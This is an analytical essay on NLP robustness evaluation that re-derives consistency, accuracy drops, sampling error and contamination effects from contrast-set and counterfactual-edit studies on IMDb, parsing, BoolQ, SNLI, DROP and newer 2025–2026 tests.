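The formulas for pairs apply directly to the five of Gardner and colleagues' datasets with one edit per pivot. All figures in the table are percentages. (The ROPES accuracies require an exact match, while its consistency uses the looser F1 rule, so its row is only approximate.)

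| Dataset | Original | Edited | Lowest possible consistency | If errors were independent | Highest possible consistency | Reported consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb | 93.8 | 84.2 | 78.0 | 79.0 | 84.2 | 77.8 |
| PERSPECTRUM | 90.3 | 85.7 | 76.0 | 77.4 | 85.7 | 78.8 |
| English parsing | 64.7 | 46.0 | 10.7 | 29.8 | 46.0 | 17.3 |
| ROPES | 47.7 | 32.5 | 0.0 | 15.5 | 32.5 | 17.6 |
| MC-TACO | 38.0 | 14.0 | 0.0 | 5.3 | 14.0 | 8.0 |

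The numbers in brackets show the consistency expected if errors were independent. Parsing is the only clear case of consistency far below that value. Its three percentages are enough to reconstruct the results for all 150 pairs.

| | Edited version right | Edited version wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Original right | 26 (45) | 71 (52) |
| Original wrong | 43 (24) | 10 (29) |

The parser got exactly one version right in 114 pairs, or 76%, as we'd expect if it usually ignored the edit. Gardner and colleagues explain that for a string like "demanded talks with", the parser has a fixed preference for linking *with* to one of the two earlier words, and follows it whatever comes next. Their claim that the parser is "almost always unable" to change its attachment seems slightly too strong. If the parser always chose between the same two words, it changed its answer in the other 36 pairs, correctly in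 26 of them.

The table also shows that the parser went from right to wrong on 71 sentences after the edits and from wrong to right on 43. The drop of 18.7 points reflects only the difference between the two, so it hides how many results changed. Many of the gains were probably undeserved, because a parser that repeats a wrong answer after an edit becomes right if the edit makes that answer correct.

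**BoolQ** shows the opposite pattern. It has 339 edited questions in 70 sets, or 4.84 per set. The model scored 86.1% on the original test and 71.1% on the edits, so independent errors would give a consistency of about 0.861 × 0.711^4.84, or 17%. The reported figure is 59.0%. (No whole number of correct answers out of 70 gives 86.1%, so that score probably comes from a larger test set than the 70 pivots. Uneven set sizes would also raise the 17% somewhat. Neither is likely to explain so large a gap.)

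The model's errors therefore cluster. It got about 98 edited questions wrong across the roughly 29 sets it failed, or more than three per failed set. It may have been unable to understand certain passages, and so missed most of the questions about them. Or it may have given the same answer to every question in a set, which would be wrong for every edit that needed the other answer. The totals don't distinguish these explanations.

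The **IMDb** figures are inconsistent with each other. With accuracies of 93.8% and 84.2%, consistency must be at least 78.0%, but the reported value is 77.8%. Rounding to one decimal place can't account for the gap. The three figures may not cover exactly the same reviews, or may come from different runs of the model. The discrepancy is only about one review in 488, but it means these figures can't support fine-grained arguments.

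They do support a rough one. The model got one version right and the other wrong in about 22% of the pairs. Since there are only two labels and every edit reverses the correct one, the model must have given both versions in those pairs the same label. Independent errors would give nearly the same figure, 20%. Either way, the model failed to respond correctly to about a fifth of the edits, twice what the 9.6-point drop suggests.

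### Three ways to state the same drop

A drop from 93.8% to 84.2% is a loss of 9.6 points. It is also a relative loss of 10%, because 9.6 is about a tenth of 93.8. And the error rate has risen from 6.2% to 15.8%, so the model makes 2.5 times as many errors. All three statements are correct, but they can put datasets in a different order:

| Dataset | Original → edited | Drop (points) | Relative loss of accuracy | Error rate multiplied by |
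|---|---|---|---|---|
| MC-TACO | 38.0 → 14.0 | 24.0 | 63% | 1.4 |
| English parsing | 64.7 → 46.0 | 18.7 | 29% | 1.5 |
| BoolQ | 86.1 → 71.1 | 15.0 | 17% | 2.1 |
| IMDb | 93.8 → 84.2 | 9.6 | 10% | 2.5 |
| PERSPECTRUM | 90.3 → 85.7 | 4.6 | 5% | 1.5 |

IMDb has the second-smallest drop in points but the largest proportional growth in errors. MC-TACO has the largest drop in points but the smallest proportional growth in errors, because its model was already wrong 62% of the time and had little room to get worse. Someone can therefore make a strong model look fragile by quoting the growth in its error rate, or defend it by quoting its relative loss in accuracy.

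Gardner and colleagues add to the confusion by using a percent sign in their abstract, which describes performance as lower by "up to 25%". They evidently mean percentage points, since the largest drop in their results is 25.7 points, on DROP. The relative drop on DROP is 32%, and on MC-TACO it is about twice that.

Percentage points are the safest default for reporting the difference between two accuracies because readers can check them by subtraction. Giving both accuracies also helps, since everything else in the table can be calculated from them.

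### Sampling error

Contrast sets are small, so any score on them is partly due to chance. If a model's true accuracy is p and the test has n independent items, the standard error of its score is √(p(1 − p)/n). About 95% of the time, the score will fall within two standard errors of p.

| Score | Items | Standard error (points) | Approximate 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb, original: 93.8% | 488 | 1.1 | 92–96% |
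| IMDb, edited: 84.2% | 488 | 1.7 | 81–87% |
| Parsing, original: 64.7% | 150 | 3.9 | 57–72% |
| Parsing, edited: 46.0% | 150 | 4.1 | 38–54% |
| Parsing, consistency: 17.3% | 150 | 3.1 | 11–23% |

The standard error of the drop needs a different formula because both scores come from the same pairs. Only pairs where the model gets exactly one of the two answers right affect the drop. If d is the share of such pairs, the standard error is √((d − (a − b)²)/n). This gives 2.1 points for IMDb, so the true drop, measured at 9.6 points, could plausibly be anywhere from 5.5 to 13.7. For parsing, the standard error is 7.0 points and the range is 5 to 32.

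So the size of the parser's drop is very uncertain, but its low consistency is much firmer evidence. Even the top of the range for consistency, 23%, is below the 25% expected from coin tosses. However, these ranges account only for random sampling error, and the parsing sentences weren't a random sample.

Halving a standard error takes four times as many items. For parsing, that would mean 600 edited sentences, which would take 100 to 150 hours at the reported 10 to 15 minutes each.

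When a set has several edits, counting every edit as a separate item makes a score look more precise than it is. BoolQ's 339 questions belong to only 70 sets, and the errors cluster within sets. Treating the set as the unit is safer, and gives the 59.0% consistency score a margin of about 12 points either way.

When a language model answers from a prompt, the prompt's wording and format are another source of error. Li and Ni (2026), in *Measured or Real?*, compared two small models on 2,365 multiple-choice questions, averaging over 16 combinations of instruction wording and answer order. Llama-3.2-3B led Qwen2-1.5B by 3.8 points when the prompt contained no solved examples, but Qwen led by 16.6 points when it contained two. More questions would have made each measurement more precise, but the two results would still have disagreed. A drop in accuracy measured with one prompt may likewise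 be larger or smaller with another.

### Humanity's First Exam

A much newer test also gives credit only when a whole group of answers is right. Google DeepMind released it on November 24, 2026. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a measure of the "reliability floor" of language models rather than the best they can do. The test has 544 easy prompts in 136 families of four. In one prompt, the model has to count the coffee mugs at the front of a picture that have no steam rising from them.

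Each family starts from a seed prompt, which had to meet three conditions:

- It tests a single ability, such as counting objects or following a rule.
- At least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four attempts. The five were OpenAI's GPT-5.5, two Claude models (Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7) and the Pro and Flash-Lite versions of Gemini 3.1.
- It is easy to explain, people can solve it without special knowledge, and a failure by a leading model would look absurd. The researchers call these "virality criteria".

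The second condition uses models' answers to select questions, which Gardner and colleagues advise against. A question needed only one wrong answer out of twenty to be kept, but the filter still removed every question that all five models answered correctly each time. Scores on this exam are therefore probably lower than scores on easy questions in general.

The five best of the 18 models in the study answered 96% to 98% of the prompts correctly on a single try. On the main measure, "family pass^4", they averaged 85.8% and ranged from 80.5% to 92.4%.

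The measure requires 16 correct answers, although its name suggests four, so any comparison of these figures with independence must use 16. Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, explains that a model has to be right on four attempts at each of the four prompts. Techkoll's *Ingen av 18 AI-modeller svarade rätt varje gång i nytt Deepmind-test* (2026), a Swedish news report, also refers to 16 correct answers in a row.

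The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, got 97.8% on a single try and 92.4% on the main measure. With 16 answers per family, independent errors would give only 0.978¹⁶, or 70%, on the main measure, so Astra's errors cluster strongly. It answered about 2.2% of prompts wrongly, which is 0.35 errors per 16 answers, and it failed 7.6% of families, so it gave between four and five wrong answers on average in each family it failed. If we counted only four answers per family, independent errors would give 0.978⁴, or 91.5%, and we would wrongly conclude that Astra's errors are scattered almost at random. Errors also cluster strongly for the top five models as a group, for which independence would predict between 52% and 72%.

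Clustering is expected when the test repeats each question, because a model that misreads a picture once is likely to misread it again. But these five models could do the tasks at least sometimes, since they all scored 100% on a lenient version of the measure that accepts success on any of four attempts. Across all 18 models, the lenient score was between 7.6 and 80.1 points higher than the strict one.

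The strict score resembles consistency, but the groups vary different things from contrast sets. According to Faisal, the variants in a group alter the wording, the objects or the layout and keep the underlying logic the same. Most contrast-set edits are meant to change the answer, whereas a reworded question presumably keeps its answer and a question about a new picture may not. A low score on Humanity's First Exam therefore shows only that a model applies a skill unreliably, while the parser's 17.3% suggests that the parser overlooks changes that matter.

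The exam also tests visual perception more than reading. Kelly and colleagues attribute 73% of the wrong answers to visual perception, and they found that extra reasoning helped much less there than on text. *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* (Rojas, 2026) reports that 31% of wrong answers came from misjudging a position, direction or path, and 23% from miscounting objects. Only 316 of the 544 prompts contain an image, so a prompt with an image was at least about twice as likely to produce a wrong answer as one without.

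## How far sentiment scores fall on edited film reviews

Crowd workers and experts made small edits to the same 488 test film reviews. Researchers have since tested models on the edited reviews, from simple word counters to networks with 13 billion parameters. In 2019 and 2020, models lost from 5 to more than 40 points on the edited versions. The best later models lose a few points at most, though the exact number depends heavily on the baseline.

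### Five models on the crowd's revisions

Kaushik and colleagues used 1,707 of their original reviews for training, 245 for tuning and 488 for testing. Each had a revised version with the opposite verdict. They compared five models. A support vector machine (SVM) and a naive Bayes classifier add up evidence from single words and ignore word order. The other three were a BiLSTM, BERT and a network built on ELMo.

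They trained each model on the originals, on the revisions, and on both together. The table shows accuracy in percent, with the training data before the arrow and the test data after it.

| Model | Originals → originals | Originals → revisions | Revisions → originals | Revisions → revisions | Both → originals | Both → revisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVM | 80.0 | 51.0 | 58.3 | 91.2 | 83.7 | 87.3 |
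| Naive Bayes | 74.9 | 47.3 | 50.9 | 88.7 | 86.1 | 91.2 |
| BiLSTM | 79.3 | 55.7 | 62.5 | 89.1 | 81.5 | 92.0 |
| ELMo | 81.9 | 66.7 | 63.8 | 82.0 | 85.0 | 92.0 |
| BERT | 87.4 | 82.2 | 80.4 | 90.8 | 88.5 | 95.1 |

(The paper's introduction gives 81.7 rather than 81.5 for the BiLSTM trained on both.)

With ordinary training, the BiLSTM lost 23.6 points on the revisions and the SVM lost 29.0, but BERT lost only 5.2. Kaushik and colleagues suggest that BERT benefited from pretraining on a large amount of general text, where the quirks of film reviews may not hold. Pretraining can't fully explain the result, because ELMo was also pretrained on general text and still lost 15.2 points.

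The SVM's predictions changed with many of the edits but not with many others, so its 51.0% is not the result of guessing, even though it is close to chance. Every revision reverses the label, so an SVM that ignored the edits would have scored 20.0%. To reach 51.0%, it must have classified both versions correctly in at least 31% of the pairs.

Increasing the training set from 1,707 original reviews to about 19,000 raised accuracy on the revisions to 60.9% for the SVM, 68.0% for the BiLSTM and 88.3% for BERT. But accuracy fell to 64.3% for ELMo and to 42.8% for naive Bayes, which is worse than chance. Naive Bayes also improved to 84.3% on the originals, so its drop from originals to revisions grew from 27.6 points to 41.5.

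### What failure in both directions implies

Every model did better on the kind of review it had trained on, and the SVM scored 11 points higher when it trained and tested on revisions than when it trained and tested on originals. If the revised reviews were just harder or more confusing, models should have done worse on them whatever their training.

Scores probably fall because some cues that go with one label in the originals go with the opposite label in the revisions. Kaushik and colleagues found that their word-counting models gave a lot of weight to words such as *horror*, *script* and *minutes* as signs of a bad review, and *romantic*, *life* and *both* as signs of a good one. Crowd workers had no reason to change these words when they revised a review, so the words ended up in reviews with the opposite label, like "runtime" in the earlier example. When the models were trained on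 both versions, these words stopped predicting the label.

Kaushik and colleagues also measured how well models could predict sentiment from the unedited text alone. They deleted every edited passage from the training reviews, which left text that fits either verdict. The SVM, naive Bayes and the BiLSTM still labelled 57.8%, 59.1% and 60.2% of the complete original reviews correctly, even though a model should learn nothing useful from such text. ELMo and BERT were at chance.

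An advantage of 8 to 10 points over guessing could account for a larger drop, because a cue in the unedited text helps on the original review and hurts on the revision. Very roughly, a 10-point advantage could produce a 20-point drop, which is most of what the BiLSTM lost. This doesn't explain ELMo's drop of 15.2 points, since ELMo learned nothing from the unedited text. Some of the loss probably comes from edits that the models misread, such as added sarcasm or "supposed to be".

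The BiLSTM trained on revised reviews scored only 62.5% on the originals, which may partly reflect the crowd workers' word choices. When they made a review positive, the words they inserted most often included *great*, *good*, *best* and *amazing*. A model trained on revisions can rely on this stock vocabulary, but people writing their own reviews are less predictable.

The same worry applies to the good results from training on both versions, because the same pool of workers edited the training and test reviews. A fair comparison also requires equal amounts of training data. A BERT trained on a mix of originals and revisions scored 1.7 points lower on originals and 9.0 points higher on revisions than a BERT trained only on originals, with 3,400 training reviews in each case.

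Tests on other kinds of text suggest that the models learned more than the editors' habits. Kaushik and colleagues ran the five models on Amazon reviews, Yelp reviews and tweets, none of which the crowd workers had edited. Models trained on the mixed data did better than those trained on the same number of original reviews in 14 of 15 comparisons. For BERT, the gains were 5.1 points on Amazon, 4.1 on Yelp and 3.6 on Twitter.

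Adding a small share of revised reviews to the training data eliminated the drop for BERT but not for the simpler models. When Kaushik and colleagues added the 1,707 revisions to the 19,000 originals, BERT scored 93.2% on originals and 93.9% on revisions, while Naive Bayes scored only 48.4% on revisions. There were eleven originals for every revision, so the original associations presumably still dominated Naive Bayes's word counts.

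### Expert edits of the same reviews

To compare expert and crowd edits, Gardner and colleagues had three annotators edit the same 488 test reviews. BERT's accuracy fell 9.6 points, from 93.8% on the originals to 84.2% on the expert edits.

They used the same BERT setup and training data as Kaushik and colleagues, but the earlier study had trained BERT on several amounts of data. Of those earlier models, the one trained on 19,000 original reviews came closest to the 93.8% score, at 93.2%. It lost 4.9 points on the crowd's revisions, so the experts' edits appear to have lowered accuracy about twice as much. The absolute difference is small, because the scores of 88.3% on the crowd's revisions and 84.2% on the experts' are only about 20 reviews apart, and they come from separately trained models. The experts' versions were also slightly harder for the DeBERTa model mentioned earlier.

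One of the expert edits quoted earlier shows how a word counter goes wrong. The editor made the review positive by changing "extremely tolerant" to "extremely amused" and "quite sick" to "quite happy", but kept the clause "even though it got a bad review in the paper".

Imagine a word counter with these weights, which are invented for the example:

| Word | Weight | In the original | In the edited version |
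|---|---|---|---|
| bad | −3 | yes | yes |
| even | −1 | yes | yes |
| sick | −2 | yes | no |
| amused | +1 | no | yes |
| happy | +2 | no | yes |
| **Total** | | **−6** | **−1** |

Both totals are negative, so the model labels both versions negative and gets the edited one wrong. The most misleading word is *bad*, which describes the newspaper's opinion, not the reviewer's. The word *even* has no sentiment here, but Kaushik and colleagues' linear models had learned to associate it with negative reviews. The edit raised the total by five, but the two unchanged words outweighed the new ones.

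Edits that turn positive reviews negative can mislead in similar ways. Another reviewer called a collection of 11 short films the greatest film of 2002 but complained about its "weakest point". In the editor's negative version, the collection "makes a less than beautiful artistic act", where only "less than" reverses the meaning of *beautiful*. *Weakest* occurs twice in both versions, although the original is full of praise. A word counter might still classify the edited review correctly because *horrendous* replaced *greatest*, but it would do so without understanding either of the quoted phrases.

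### Later models and a suspiciously high score

By 2023, the drop had nearly disappeared. Gupta and colleagues fine-tuned 19 models, with between 60 million and 13 billion parameters, and reported the best result on each test, along with the gap between that result and the same model's score on the corresponding ordinary test. Adding the gap to the result gives the ordinary score.

| Test | Best accuracy (%) | Compared with that model's ordinary test | Implied ordinary score (%) |
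|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd revisions | 94.5 | 2.1 points lower | 96.6 |
| Expert edits | 95.7 | 0.3 points lower | 96.0 |
| The same reviews, unedited | 99.6 | 4.3 points higher | 95.3 |

The expert edits no longer look harder than the crowd's. Since the implied ordinary scores differ, however, each row must come from a different model or from a model with different training data. (The paper also lists 99.6% for the unedited and expert-edited reviews together. That must be a mistake, because there are equally many of each, and the average of 99.6 and 95.7 is below 97.7.)

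The 99.6% accuracy is oddly high. The model made about two errors in 488 reviews, but it gets nearly 5% of ordinary reviews wrong, so it should have made about 23. The standard error at its usual accuracy is about one percentage point, so a gap of 4.3 points is very unlikely to be luck.

A likely cause is that the model was trained on these reviews. Kaushik and colleagues drew all their reviews from the training half of the IMDb collection, including the 488 they set aside for testing. Anyone who later trains a model on the whole training half, as is standard, therefore includes the original test reviews and their gold labels unless they remove them first.

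The pivots could also be easy, since Kaushik and colleagues left out the longest fifth of the reviews. This is unlikely, because two other models did not score unusually high on them. Gupta and colleagues also tested Mistral-7B, an open model from 2023, with eight solved examples in the prompt and no fine-tuning. It scored 94.5% on the pivots, only 0.7 points above its ordinary score. The BERT that Kaushik and colleagues trained on 19,000 reviews, which apparently did not include the test reviews, scored 93.2% on the pivots. A direct check would be to take the model that scored 99.6%, retrain it without those 488 reviews, and see whether its score falls to about 95%.

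Training on the pivots could inflate the drop in two ways. It raises the score on the unedited reviews, and it might also lower the score on the edited ones, because a model that has memorized a review as positive may give the same label to a near-copy that is now negative. A model's apparent insensitivity to edits could therefore be partly due to memorization.

The same problem may affect consistency, which requires a correct answer on the pivot. Gupta and colleagues found that consistency on IMDb had improved greatly since 2020, but they measured it with Flan-T5-11B, a Google model that had been trained on the IMDb training data.

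### One score, three different drops

The best score on the expert edits, 95.7%, is a good example of how much the baseline matters.

The model scored 0.3 points lower on the edited reviews than on its own ordinary test, but that test may not have consisted of full IMDb reviews. The implied ordinary score of 96.0% matches the 95.99% that T5-11B, another Google model, reached after training on SST-2, the two-label version of the Stanford Sentiment Treebank. SST-2 consists mainly of single sentences. If the model is T5-11B, the 0.3 points are the difference between its scores on edited reviews and on unedited sentences.

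Gupta and colleagues also ran this T5-11B on the ordinary IMDb test, where it scored 95.3%, 0.4 points lower than on the edited reviews.

The drop is 3.9 points when measured from 99.6%, the best score on the unedited versions of the same reviews. The two scores come from different models, and the higher one is probably inflated.

| Baseline for the 95.7% on expert edits | Baseline score (%) | Change (points) |
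|---|---|---|
| Ordinary IMDb test, if the model is T5-11B | 95.3 | +0.4 |
| The model's own ordinary test | 96.0 | −0.3 |
| Best score on the unedited reviews, by another model | 99.6 | −3.9 |

The unedited reviews are the natural baseline for a contrast set because they have the same topics, lengths and writers as the edited ones. If the model has trained on them, new reviews from the same source are a better baseline. Mistral-7B may come closest to a clean comparison in this study because nobody fine-tuned it on the unedited reviews, though its general training text could have included IMDb reviews. Its score fell 1.7 points, from 94.5% on the unedited reviews to 92.8% on the edited ones.

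Gupta and colleagues did not test proprietary models or any with hundreds of billions of parameters, so these figures don't directly measure the strongest models of 2023 or today. The edited reviews may also leave little room to measure further improvement. People scored about 94% on both versions, and a model that scores 95.7% gets only 21 of the 488 edited reviews wrong. People would probably disagree about some of those 21.

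### WhatsApp messages with the sentiment flipped

More recent tests use other kinds of text and have a language model write the edits. *Reasoning Beyond Labels* (Ochieng, Thieme and colleagues, 2025) uses WhatsApp messages from health groups for young people living with HIV in Nairobi. The messages mix English, Swahili and Sheng, a local urban slang. For each of 1,547 positive or negative messages, GPT-4 wrote three versions with the opposite sentiment and then chose the best one. Some edits were tiny, such as changing *Napenda wazo lako* ("I like your idea") to *Sipendi wazo lako* ("I dislike your idea").

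Two versions of GPT-4 scored slightly higher on the flipped messages than on the originals, while most of the smaller models seemed to do much worse. But the reported score, "effective F1", is F1 multiplied by the share of messages for which the model gave a valid label. The last column shows effective F1 divided by that share, which is the F1 on just the messages with valid labels. All scores run from 0 to 100.

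| Model | Effective F1, original | Effective F1, flipped | Flipped messages answered (%) | F1 on answered flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo | 96.0 | 98.0 | 100.0 | 98.0 |
| GPT-4-32k | 97.0 | 98.0 | 100.0 | 98.0 |
| Phi-4 | 94.0 | 78.6 | 99.5 | 79.0 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 94.0 | 46.6 | 47.6 | 97.9 |
| Mistral-7B | 89.2 | 46.6 | 47.6 | 97.9 |
| OpenChat-3.5 | 91.0 | 44.1 | 47.4 | 93.0 |
| Llama-3-8B | 78.3 | 34.9 | 37.6 | 92.8 |

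Four models lost more than 40 points, almost entirely because of missing answers. When they did give a label, it was usually right, though they may have skipped the hardest messages, which would inflate the scores in the last column. Still, Gemma, Mistral and OpenChat come from different developers and answered almost exactly the same share of messages, which hints at a shared technical cause, such as a problem with the output format, more than at three separate failures to understand sentiment. Phi-4, a small Microsoft model, is the clearest case of real misclassification, because it answered nearly every message and still lost 15.4 points.

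The high GPT-4 scores are also likely to be inflated, because GPT-4 wrote and selected the flipped messages. Six people rated a sample of 50 and judged the change of sentiment clear in 79% of cases and the message natural in 68%, while GPT-4 acting as a judge gave 98% and 97%. The two GPT-4 models therefore probably agreed with the intended label on some messages that people found unclear. Ochieng and colleagues also noticed that GPT-4 often used a harsh or exaggerated tone when making a message negative, and exaggeration makes a flip easier to classify.

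### Spanish political posts

In November 2026, Valverde-Rebaza, Rendón and colleagues adapted this method in *Evaluating Cultural Reasoning and Robustness in LLMs for Spanish Political Discourse*. They used 1,354 social media posts about the 2024 Mexican elections, which three native speakers had labelled as positive, negative or neutral. All three agreed on 849 posts. The researchers flipped the 917 posts that weren't neutral.

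Each model wrote its own flips, three per post. In one version of the test, the researchers kept only the flip with the lowest perplexity, meaning the one whose wording was most predictable to the model. The table shows F1 for that version, with no solved examples in the prompt.

| Model | Agreed posts, original | Agreed posts, flipped | Disputed posts, original | Disputed posts, flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
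| GPT-4.1-mini | 88 | 65 | 44 | 55 |
| DeepSeek-R1 8B | 76 | 27 | 39 | 32 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 76 | 30 | 39 | 34 |

Selecting the model's top-ranked candidate or adding solved examples to the prompt changed each of these scores by at most four points.

GPT-4.1-mini's 23-point drop on the agreed posts may be an artifact of how F1 was averaged. The original posts have three possible labels, but none of the flipped posts should be neutral. If the reported F1 is a plain average over all three labels, the neutral label contributes zero and even a nearly perfect model can't score above about 67, so a score of 65 would be excellent. If the average is weighted by how often each label occurs, the maximum is 100 and the drop is real. The two smaller models did badly under either method.

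GPT-4.1-mini did better on sentiment-flipped versions of posts that had divided the human annotators than on the original posts. Valverde-Rebaza and colleagues suggest that the model's rewrites sometimes stated the sentiment more plainly. The absence of neutral posts may also have made the task easier.

Since the models wrote their own tests, a low score has two possible causes. Llama may have misread a review whose sentiment was clearly reversed, or it may have failed to reverse the sentiment and then labelled the result correctly. The researchers acknowledge this and did not have people check the edited reviews. They also warn against generalising from three relatively small models to larger ones. Giving every model the same edited reviews, with labels confirmed by people, would show whether a model scored low because it misread the reviews or because it edited them badly.

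## How far scores fall in reading, inference, parsing and arithmetic

BERT lost 9.6 points on the expert edits of IMDb film reviews, and models lost more than that on eight of the nine other datasets for which Gardner and colleagues built contrast sets.

### The other nine contrast sets

The table lists the datasets from the smallest drop to the largest. Exact match, unlike F1, gives no partial credit. "Attachment" is the share of the chosen prepositions that the parser links to the right word.

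| Dataset | Metric | Edited examples | Sets | Original | Edited | Drop (points) | Consistency (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PERSPECTRUM | accuracy | 217 | 217 | 90.3 | 85.7 | 4.6 | 78.8 |
| MATRES | accuracy | 401 | 239 | 73.2 | 63.3 | 9.9 | 40.6 |
| BoolQ | accuracy | 339 | 70 | 86.1 | 71.1 | 15.0 | 59.0 |
| Quoref | F1 | 700 | 415 | 70.5 | 55.4 | 15.1 | 29.9 |
| ROPES | exact match | 974 | 974 | 47.7 | 32.5 | 15.2 | 17.6 |
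| NLVR2 | accuracy | 994 | 479 | 76.4 | 61.1 | 15.3 | 30.1 |
| English parsing | attachment | 150 | 150 | 64.7 | 46.0 | 18.7 | 17.3 |
| MC-TACO | exact match | 646 | 646 | 38.0 | 14.0 | 24.0 | 8.0 |
| DROP | F1 | 947 | 623 | 79.9 | 54.2 | 25.7 | 39.0 |

(The paper's appendix gives 983 edited examples for NLVR2 instead of 994.)

Gardner and colleagues warn against comparing the rows, because the models differ, as do the sizes and designs of the sets. They used RoBERTa for four of these datasets and a different system for each of the other five. The results therefore don't show that DROP is the task models understand least.

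The metric alone can change the order. In MC-TACO, a model reads a short text and a question, such as how often a man drinks, and judges whether each of several candidate answers is plausible. Under exact match, a question counts as correct only if every judgement is right. With four candidates and independent errors, a model that judges 80% of candidates correctly gets 41% of questions right, and one that judges 70% correctly gets 24%. A 10-point fall in accuracy on individual candidates therefore becomes a 17-point fall in exact match.

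Scores can also fall further on some tasks than on others. Suppose every edit changes the correct answer but the model never changes its own. On NLVR2, where the answer is true or false, the model would be right only where it had been wrong, and accuracy would drop from 76.4% to 23.6%. On DROP, where the answer is usually a number, a date or a name, a wrong answer rarely becomes right by accident, so the score would fall from 79.9 to almost zero.

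Some edits make the task harder for people too. For three of these datasets, the researchers tested themselves on at least 100 original examples and one edited version of each. Their scores were 1.2 points lower on the edited versions for PERSPECTRUM, 3.0 for ROPES and 6.8 for Quoref. The models' drops on ROPES and Quoref are almost identical, but the human results suggest that more of the Quoref drop comes from harder questions. Some Quoref edits add a step, for example by asking for the nationality of the person who hides their identity instead of just asking who that person is. With so few examples, the difference between 6.8 and 3.0 could easily be due to chance.

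### What one average hides

To see which edits caused trouble on DROP, Gardner and colleagues sorted 100 of them by type:

| Type of edit | Share of the sample (%) | F1 after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Add a reasoning step | 38 | 67.5 |
| Invert the meaning (*shortest* → *longest*) | 37 | 53.2 |
| Reorder events | 25 | 47.3 |

The model had the least trouble with the longer questions, which one might expect to be hardest. The low score on reordered events makes sense because the crowd workers who wrote DROP typically named events in passage order when they asked which of two came first. A model can therefore do well on the ordinary test by following that order, but it loses that advantage when an edit breaks the pattern. Many of these questions offer only two events, so 47.3 is not far from the score expected from guessing.

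The sample is small, however. The 20-point gap between added steps and reordered events has a standard error of up to 12.5 points, so the order of the rows isn't certain.

The MATRES breakdown is even weaker evidence of a difference between types of edit. The model got 66.5% right when an edit changed the order in which events appear in the text, 61.8% when it changed a verb's tense, and 60.0% when it changed a word such as *before*. Gardner and colleagues describe the model as comparatively better at order of appearance, but with roughly 200 order edits and 100 edits to words such as *before*, the 6.5-point gap is only about one standard error.

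In parsing, a high average score can hide a specific failure. The same kind of parser finds the right parent for 95.7% of words on the Penn Treebank, the standard test for English. But on the contrast set, it mostly attached ambiguous prepositions to the same word even after an edit changed the right answer. An ordinary test is unlikely to reveal this because such prepositions are rare. If they made up 2% of all words and a parser got half of them wrong, its overall score would fall by only one point.

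### Inference with a new premise

Kaushik and colleagues found that scores fell much more in natural language inference than in sentiment analysis. Each revised SNLI pair has either a new premise or a new hypothesis. For example, "An elderly woman in a crowd pushing a wheelchair" entails that there is an elderly woman in a crowd. One worker replaced *woman* with *person* in the premise, which changed the correct label from entailment to neutral.

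The table shows BERT's accuracy in percent after training on different data:

| Training data | Original pairs | Revised premises | Revised hypotheses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,670 original pairs | 72.2 | 39.7 | 59.5 |
| 8,300 original pairs | 77.8 | 44.6 | 66.1 |
| 500,000 original pairs | 90.4 | 54.3 | 74.3 |
| 8,300 pairs, four fifths of them revised | 73.5 | 64.6 | 69.6 |

With the full training set, BERT lost 36.1 points on revised premises and 16.1 on revised hypotheses, compared with about five on film reviews revised by crowd workers. Training on the full set, which was 300 times the size of the smallest, raised every score but did not narrow the gap on revised premises, which was 32.5 points with the smallest set.

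Models that rely on cues in the hypothesis do especially badly on revised premises. Workers kept each hypothesis and wrote one new premise for each of the two other labels. A model that sees only the hypothesis gives the same answer to the original pair and both revisions. If that answer is right for the original, it is wrong for both revisions. If it is wrong for the original, it is right for exactly one of them. Kaushik and colleagues trained a BiLSTM on hypotheses alone, and it scored 69.0% on the original pairs. Its expected score on the revised premises was therefore about (100 − 69.0)/2, or 15.5%, and its actual score was 15.4%.

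By the same arithmetic, BERT would have scored about 5% on revised premises if it had repeated its original answers. It scored 54.3%, so the premise affected its answers in about half the cases or more.

The smaller drop on revised hypotheses probably doesn't mean those pairs are a fairer test. The hypothesis-only BiLSTM scored 53.2% on them, well above the majority baseline of 34.6%. Workers who rewrote the hypotheses apparently left some of the same cues as the workers who wrote the originals, and those cues still helped the model.

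Training BERT on revised pairs, rather than the same number of original pairs, raised its accuracy on revised premises by 20 points. It also lowered accuracy on the originals by 4.3 points, roughly as one would expect when a model loses a shortcut that worked on them.

### Which sets were still hard in 2023

Gupta and colleagues wanted to know which of these tests still exposed weaknesses in models newer than BERT. They collected the pairs of training and test data used in 177 papers on robustness from 2020 to 2022. They kept 13 training datasets, each used in at least four papers, and 101 pairs.

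They then fine-tuned their 19 models, the largest with 13 billion parameters, on the training data. They trained most models three times with different random seeds and averaged the results. For the challenge sets, they considered only models that scored at least 85 on the ordinary test, since nobody would want to deploy a worse one.

| Challenge data | Best score | Compared with that model's ordinary test (points) |
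|---|---|---|
| HANS, lexical overlap | 98.9 | +6.8 |
| Single-word substitutions in SNLI | 97.9 | +6.7 |
| MNLI-hard | 88.4 | −3.0 |
| SNLI-hard | 85.5 | −6.6 |
| SNLI, crowd-revised pairs | 82.9 | −9.2 |
| HANS, constituent | 71.2 | −21.1 |
| HANS, subsequence | 70.3 | −21.9 |
| Adversarial NLI, first round | 66.0 | −26.1 |
| Adversarial NLI, third round | 49.6 | −42.5 |
| SQuAD with distracting sentences | 84.1 | −9.7 |
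| BoolQ contrast set | 79.3 | −9.9 |
| PAWS-QQP | 50.9 | −42.2 |

(The paper also lists 98.9% for HANS as a whole. That can't be right, because the best scores on two of its three parts are near 70%.)

The single-word substitutions and the lexical overlap part of HANS were no longer hard. The other two parts of HANS were still hard, and always answering "entailment" would score 50% on them. A model can learn that swapping the subject and object changes the meaning and still assume that a sentence entails any clause inside it.

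PAWS-QQP asks models to decide whether two questions mean the same thing when they use nearly the same words in a different order. The best model scored 93.1% on ordinary question pairs from Quora but only 50.9% on PAWS-QQP, about as well as a coin toss. The gap was almost as large as on the third round of Adversarial NLI.

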